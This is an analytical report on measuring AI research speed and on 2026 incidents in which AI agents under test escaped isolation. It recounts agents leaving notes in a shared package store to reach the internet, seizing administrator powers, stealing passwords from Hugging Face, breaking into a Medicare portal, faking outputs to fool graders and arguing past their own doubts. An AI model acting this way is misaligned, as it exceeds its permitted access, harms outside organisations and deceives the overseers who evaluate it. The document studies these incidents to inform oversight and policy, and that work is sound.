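chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

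where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks.

Globaia traces the horizon from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, METR can judge it only by the few longest tasks. If there were five of these, succeeding at three instead of two would raise the model's score on them from 40% to 60%.

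Longer tasks would help, but making them takes a lot of work. Timing three people on each of a hundred new 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, more than six years for one person. If the next models doubled the horizon within months, METR would soon need another set.

According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This shows that the model is very capable, but if the next model also gets "at least 16 hours", the two results won't show whether progress is speeding up. Toner and colleagues had called the steady trend in this measure unusually helpful for forecasting, but the trend became hard to extend at about the time Anthropic's progress accelerated.

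Tests also favour neat tasks. Much real research is "messy", as Toner and colleagues put it, with vague instructions, other people to deal with and no simple way to measure success. A long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore overstate what a model could do in a laboratory.

### What outsiders want companies to report

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wants companies to supply evidence that public tests cannot provide. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, before she joined METR, she proposed that each company publish its best internal test scores every three months, whether or not it had released the model. She also wanted companies to report what fraction of code changes AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed. This would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because the need for human approval limits how fast progress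 can go, and it would show how much companies defer to their agents. She also proposed staff surveys and reporting the results of any internal randomised trials.

Cotra does not expect test scores alone to prompt anyone to warn of danger, because researchers write harder tests each time models reach the maximum score. She thinks the strongest evidence would be a company making discoveries faster than before, which she calls a "very late but also very clear signal". It may come too late to be of much use, since she thinks uncontrollably powerful AI could follow the automation of AI research within a year.

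The table compares some of the indicators that Cotra and Toner's group proposed with the figures available for Anthropic.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of tasks that staff delegate to AI | Toner and colleagues | Claude leads 26% of research and development |
| Code that AI both writes and reviews | Cotra | Claude writes over 80%, but this does not count review |
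| Changes in hiring | Toner and colleagues | Junior share of technical hires down from 27% to 9% |
| Staff's own estimates | Both | About 12 times as productive |
| Gap between internal and public models | Toner and colleagues | Three unreleased models in METR's data |
| Pace of progress | Both | About 1.9 times the earlier rate |

This is much more than an outsider could have known when Cotra gave the interview, but it all concerns one company, Anthropic, which chose what to reveal.

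Cotra would prefer companies to report to the public rather than only to a government agency. She thinks small agencies cannot interpret the evidence fast enough. She also thinks they cannot create the common knowledge needed to sound an alarm, where people know about a danger and know that everyone else knows. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her first point. A specialist team with excellent access took eleven weeks and still disagreed internally, so a few officials reading confidential reports would be unlikely to do better.

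McCandlish raises the main objection, which is that publication also informs competitors. Some Georgetown workshop participants who had worked in government added that companies already share information with agencies quite willingly, and that a strict legal duty might lead companies to let lawyers decide what to disclose. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government the details and everyone else a general report. Anthropic's arrangement with METR was a private version of this. The public learned the approximate pace but had to take most of the reasons on trust. That may be enough for a debate in parliament, but it is a weak basis for an expensive regulation that the companies oppose.

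### Why better figures may not settle the argument

Toner and colleagues also warn that more data may not show in advance whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Besides an explosion and a gradual fading of the feedback, they describe two ways automation could proceed. AI might automate some tasks completely while people remain slow at the others, or people might keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do.

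Anthropic's doubling is consistent with all of these. If AI does half of the work instantly and cannot help with the other half, the whole goes exactly twice as fast, and better AI cannot speed it up further unless it learns to do some of the remaining work. A company in that position and a company at the start of an explosion would publish the same figure this year. The figures would probably differ by next year, but by then the second company would have made at least two years' worth of progress.

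Tests are least informative about the work that would distinguish the two cases. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas, then setting the direction of research. They knew of no tests for the top two rungs, and they expect little evidence about them until shortly before AI automates everything. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next.

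Evidence about bottlenecks, the tasks or shortages that would hold back further acceleration, could also help. METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted METR's analysis of them. The redaction is unfortunate because someone who expects progress to stall could learn more from that analysis than from another estimate of the current pace.

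### Discoveries as warning signs

AI companies also publish research that their models do in other fields. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that the public could not use. Many included proofs in Lean, which anyone can check with free software. OpenAI cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Like Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the manuscripts gave outsiders direct evidence of what the model could do.

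A reader can verify an AI model's proof without knowing how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or how much help it had. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Success in mathematics is some evidence that a model could do the parts of AI research that have clear scores, but not that it could choose a good research programme.

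In experimental science, it can be hard to establish what AI contributed. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude began with the group's unpublished work, the discovery is much weaker evidence of automated research. An independent laboratory could confirm the biology by repeating the experiment, but that would not settle who deserves the credit.

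Companies can easily publicise such results because they are proud of them and most people welcome them, which is also why few people will treat them as warnings. A new enzyme might lead to a medicine, and a proof harms nobody. A minister who hears that an unreleased model has written 722 mathematics papers is more likely to congratulate the company than to ask what else the model is working on.

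## Incidents of 2026 in which agents under development reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack when hundreds of copies of it broke into another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets, and the agents targeted it because it might hold something that would help them with their test.

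### How the attack began

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. During a training run on 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get online through one of its few tools, a shared store of software packages inside the company. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, found that it could leave a note in the store for other agents. More agents came across such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were getting onto the internet with the help of the notes.

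The July test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model in OpenAI's own trials, and some of them are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. This model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but only a few employees used it, for research.

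OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of the internal model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, the attacking agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems, collected passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

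The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked. Within hours the agents had worked out a general way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the marking system would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the system worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the marking system and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its results closely. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's marking system did not read the records, so the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

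The agent's motive affects how worrying a case is. An agent that breaks into a system to steal test answers is cheating, but one that breaks in to find out how evaluators catch cheating is also preparing to deceive them. About 7% of the records the investigators reviewed contained output that agents had faked, always in small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated marking system, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

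Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact anything not already public. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. There was far too much material for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol may have been too charitable to the agents, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should also establish whether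 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which were both outside this investigation's scope. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents crashed the package store through heavy use, and the next day investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet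 access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff had seen the signs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who had the authority to stop the tests, did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Noticing and attributing, the first two delays in the sum for usable time, can therefore take long even inside a laboratory.

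Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real alarms from noise. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and reconstructed the events in hours instead of days. It still did not know whose agents they were, and suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It did not consider that a developer might have lost control of its own test.

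The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own part in the attack through a separate incident on 19 July, when agents in other test runs broke into OpenAI's cloud systems and set off an alarm. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

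OpenAI's account changed during its investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company originally describing the more capable model involved as "pre-release". In August OpenAI called the main model a research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction matters because outsiders can expect to test a pre-release model before long, but would never have been able to test this prototype. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records other revisions, including an admission that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates and explains them.

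### Break-ins that developers found by looking back

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, three in all. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environment. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

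In the most serious case, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic tried to notify the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

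OpenAI found the Australian case while reviewing its own records. In June it had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, which TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes as part of an internal test of capabilities. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on papers that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard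 about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" and the agent's contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so "entirely normal" looks too generous in light of the November papers.

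The table lists these cases and three earlier or related ones that OpenAI described in its August report. It is not a complete list for the year. For events that lasted several days, the lag starts on the first day.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | First to notice | Disclosure lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's three breaches | April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 |
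| OpenAI agent uses a stranger's Hugging Face login key | 13 May | Not stated | By 26 August | OpenAI | Up to 105 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI | 98 |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package store | 26 June | 5 July | By 26 August | OpenAI | Up to 61 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August | OpenAI | Up to 38 |

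The attack on Hugging Face became public much sooner than the others, and it is the only one that a victim found. Six cases are too few to prove that incidents found by victims become public sooner, but victims have an obvious reason to disclose them. A company that has just suffered a break-in has customers to warn and little to lose by saying that somebody else's AI was responsible.

Secrecy explains less of the other delays than one might expect, because the longest delay in both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases came before anyone had read the records. Anthropic took at least 85 days to learn of its earliest breaches, then published within six days. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government. The government told the public 14 days later, the same day that Coker (2026) reported the breach in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare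 Portal*. OpenAI's 29-day delay is harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, 83 days before the email. The government's figure of 84 days combines an American date with an Australian one. The extra day makes no practical difference, but the 98 days between the breach and the announcement might. If AI capability doubled every four months, models would have become about 1.7 times as capable in that time.

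### Badly built tests or badly behaved agents

Some of the people involved do not see these events as signs of dangerous aims. Anthropic calls its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a mismatch between what a model tries to do and what its developers want. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude had instructions to break into a target, had been told that nothing it could reach was real, and used an open connection rather than forcing its way out. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and Fortune (2026) quotes an engineer who worked on the company's investigation saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other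 agents.

This is a reasonable but incomplete reading of Anthropic's cases. A human security expert who had been told that an exercise was sealed off might also attack a realistic target. But Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and it carried on each time. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's conduct fell short. Only the newest of the three models stopped, which is encouraging, but each model faced a different situation, so three cases cannot show that newer models behave better.

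This reading is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. Flaws in the test explain how the agents got out and why they looked for a way to cheat, but not why hundreds of agents joined an attack they knew was out of bounds. OpenAI's findings suggest that training contributed a lot to this. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model probed its surroundings in unauthorised ways more and more often as training went on. In some cases, the training process had rewarded it for completing tasks that way. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so it blames the equipment less than Anthropic does.

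The Medicare breach may be the hardest case to blame on a faulty test, although it did the least damage. Nobody had told the agent to hack anything. It was doing desk research of a kind that many customers might ask for, and it broke in after a website refused its requests. The case shows that such behaviour can occur outside a hacking test, but not that customers' agents would do the same, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product.

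Readers can also agree that the agents had no dangerous aims and still find the cases alarming. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass a test, and none aimed to hurt Hugging Face or gain power for its own sake. But the system that Stix and colleagues feared was also just trying to do its task. The cases are much weaker evidence for the fear of an AI that schemes patiently, because the agents wrote out their plans in plain words and hardly any tried to hide from people.

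If the tests were mainly at fault, better isolation and clearer instructions should almost end such incidents. If training is also teaching models to get around restrictions, developers will keep seeing similar behaviour in new places, including well-built tests and everyday work. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July is some evidence for the second prediction, but it is weak because OpenAI closed only the gaps it knew about and the main model had already learned during training that such gaps existed.

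### Why the warnings came from testing

Neither ordering, in its simple form, predicts that the clearest warnings would come from agents under development. In 2026 the most alarming behaviour occurred inside the laboratories, as the science-first picture suggests, but the public heard about it because the agents reached systems outside them.

Testing is a likely time for an agent to reach outside systems. Developers give their most capable models hard problems and a lot of time, run thousands of copies at once and turn off the safeguards to see what the models can do. A customer's agent works under much tighter restrictions. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was available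 to the public. If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, customers could have used that model for years without seeing what it would do with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's records were also far better evidence than anything a victim could collect. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell who had sent the agents or what their goal was. OpenAI's investigators had about 1,300 full records that included the agents' written reasoning, so they could see which agents expressed doubts and why most of them went ahead. This supports the argument that a laboratory would be easier to inspect than a market of products, provided that it lets outsiders in.

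### What the disclosed cases leave out

Disclosed incidents are a biased sample, because most ways an incident can become public depend on it reaching somebody outside. OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had seized administrator powers over the internal package store. They told the software's maker about the flaw, but the public learned of the takeover only in August, because the attack on Hugging Face had followed. If the agents had gone no further, outsiders might have seen only an ordinary software update. The same is true of the agent that used a stranger's login key in May. It did reach an outside company, but apparently nobody there noticed.

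Most of the incidents in the table became known through a single chain of events. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own agents, and its announcement prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI later searched its records and found the Medicare breach. OpenAI might have discovered the attack anyway, since its alarm on 19 July led it to the stolen passwords. But it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have reviewed 141,006 test runs that month without OpenAI's announcement.

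A method from ecology gives a rough idea of how many incidents could be missing. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Here the break-ins found by the developers' investigations are one catch, and those that victims noticed themselves are the other. The investigations identified four victims for which it is fairly clear whether they had already noticed: Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached. Only Hugging Face had. If victims in general notice one break-in out of four, then at a company that never searches its records, there would be three unknown cases for each one that a victim reports.

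Four victims are far too few for a reliable estimate, and one in four is probably too high because the attack on Hugging Face was enormous and the company had unusually good monitoring. A small firm with a weak password might never notice a break-in, or might blame a human hacker. The calculation also leaves out incidents that harm nobody outside the developer, such as an agent altering a log.

Counting incidents by company would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic's three breaches are known partly because it searched for them. A developer with no known breaches might run safer tests, or it might not have read its transcripts. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many runs the company had reviewed, what it had searched for and whether an independent reviewer had checked a sample. Anthropic published the number of runs it reviewed, and at the time of its announcement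 it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

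## How fast companies and governments acted, and what the law lets officials see

No law required Anthropic to search its test runs for break-ins or OpenAI to let outside investigators read its records. Most of what governments did about the summer's incidents was also voluntary. By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, senators had introduced several bills, but no federal law specifically required a developer to report such an event.

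### The response from July to December

The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the attack. Counting from Hugging Face's own disclosure would add five.

| Date | Days | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Company decision |
| 25 September | 66 | OpenAI has paused further work on its most capable models | Company decision |
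| 25 September | 66 | The US announces an AI incident channel and dialogue with China | Diplomatic statement |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 September | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue agents | Hearing |
| 1 October | 72 | Two senators announce the AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill |
| 4 October | 75 | President Trump announces a federal task force | Executive decision |
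| 9 October | 80 | The task force has told developers to report incidents | Statement |
| 16 October | 87 | Three agencies publish practices for handling incidents | Voluntary guidance |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
| 12 November | 114 | The task force discusses reporting standards | Statement |
| 3 December | 135 | The six companies agree dates for carrying out the Accord | Voluntary commitment |

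The companies acted first. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 19 November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A company can start a pause within hours, and end it just as easily, because nobody has to vote on it.

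In mid-September, OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By early December, OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

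Congress took ten weeks to hold its hearing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September, and his subcommittee met on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and that the company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked Congress to require embedded evaluations during development and internal use, and to make companies preserve their agents' written reasoning. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

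The following day, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the main American law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Dickinson Wright notes that one large provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Developers cannot shift the blame this way for their own tests, which involve no customer. But the bill concerns hacking damage, so officials would learn little from it about misbehaviour that never left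 the laboratory.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its AI Responsibility Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a continuation of self-regulation. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document sets out four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks the team, and a board committee reviews the whole arrangement. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal responded that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

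The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January, which is 194 days after OpenAI's announcement. If the companies meet these dates, that would be fast for a new auditing system.

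The task force, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force, is harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning to laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force had just learned that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website, and it said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. This demand is worded like a rule, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, notes that the announcement came with no means of checking compliance and no stated penalty. The task force's charter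 allows it to consider recommending a legal duty to notify the government, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. On 17 October, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

By November, officials had moved from threats to incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that officials discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical industries could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says instead that officials at the same meeting asked agencies to limit liability for twelve months so that AI companies would come forward. The difference matters because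 protecting a bank that reports an attack helps officials find victims, while protecting a developer helps them learn what its agents did.

The elections improved the prospects for legislation, but passing it would still be hard. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, written before all the results were in, gave at least 252 and 54. On Wiblin's count, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven, plus up to forty House Republicans, to override a veto. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win that much support, though he says the evidence is less clear than for measures such as export controls.

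None of this is slow compared with the responses to earlier accidents. American regulators took seventeen months to tighten their rules after Three Mile Island. Senators and representatives had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, before the attack. Later bills include the AI Risk Management and Security Act, sponsored by three Democratic senators and described in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

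### What existing law requires developers to reveal

Some state and European duties were in force when the attack happened. They apply much more fully to a model that a company sells than to one it keeps for itself.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. A model used only inside the company doesn't need its own public report. The developer must still publish a general framework that covers risks from internal use, and must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.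 State officials may therefore know more about an internal model than the public does, but only what the company chose to include in its summary.

A separate part of the law covers incidents and sets a high threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it. This is unsurprising given the statute's wording. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An AI system deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

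The altered log in the fictional laboratory comes closest to falling under that last provision, because an agent deceived its developer outside any test designed to provoke deception. But the company is the first to judge whether hiding one failed run materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If it decides that it doesn't, nobody outside the company will know that the issue came up.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 but a very similar list of reportable incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. It adds that SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger, so an official might still hear about an incident from someone who worked on it.

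The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Act is vague about reporting deadlines, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific ones. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, according to GovAI, but the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

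European law also ties its duties to putting a model on the market. The Act's preamble says that these duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Of the two models in the attack, only GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. If Sol had not taken part, a less cooperative company might have argued that it did not have to report the attack to the EU.

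| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident that triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Nearly the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
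| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
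| Does the public see the report? | No, only an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No, only an annual report by the office | No |

### How far AI moves while a bill becomes law

Suppose a bill takes 18 months to get from introduction to first enforcement, and AI capability doubles every four months. The delay then spans 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and

2^4.5 ≈ 23

so the models that inspectors eventually examine are about 23 times as capable as the ones that prompted the bill.

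Eighteen months is a reasonable guess. SB 53 took about twelve months from introduction to taking effect, and the RAISE Act will have taken about twenty-two. IFP's seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks that models can complete is more doubtful, since more recent estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

| Time from bill to enforcement | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
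|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, like SB 53 | 3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 512 times |
| 22 months, like the RAISE Act | 9 times | 45 times | 2,048 times |

The calculation assumes that progress keeps a constant pace and that one number can describe it. If that number is task length, an agent that could do one day's work when a senator introduced the bill could do about four and a half weeks' work when the law took effect. This 23-fold increase in task length would not necessarily make the agent 23 times as dangerous or as hard to inspect.

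A duty to report deaths within fifteen days works equally well for a weak model and a strong one, so the law as a whole would not be 23 times out of date. Technical definitions go out of date much faster. Dario Amodei estimates that better methods bring a fourfold gain each year. At that rate, a model built 18 months later would need only an eighth of the computing to reach the same ability. If the earlier model had just crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, an equally capable successor could fall well below it. The largest companies would still be covered because they keep training bigger models, but a smaller developer might not be. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would then have to pass them.

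### Proposals to shorten the delays

A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between a developer discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, then another 29 to tell the government. California's fifteen-day limit, had it applied, would have reduced the total from about 84 days to 70. New York's 72-hour limit would have reduced it to 58, and a 24-hour limit to 56.

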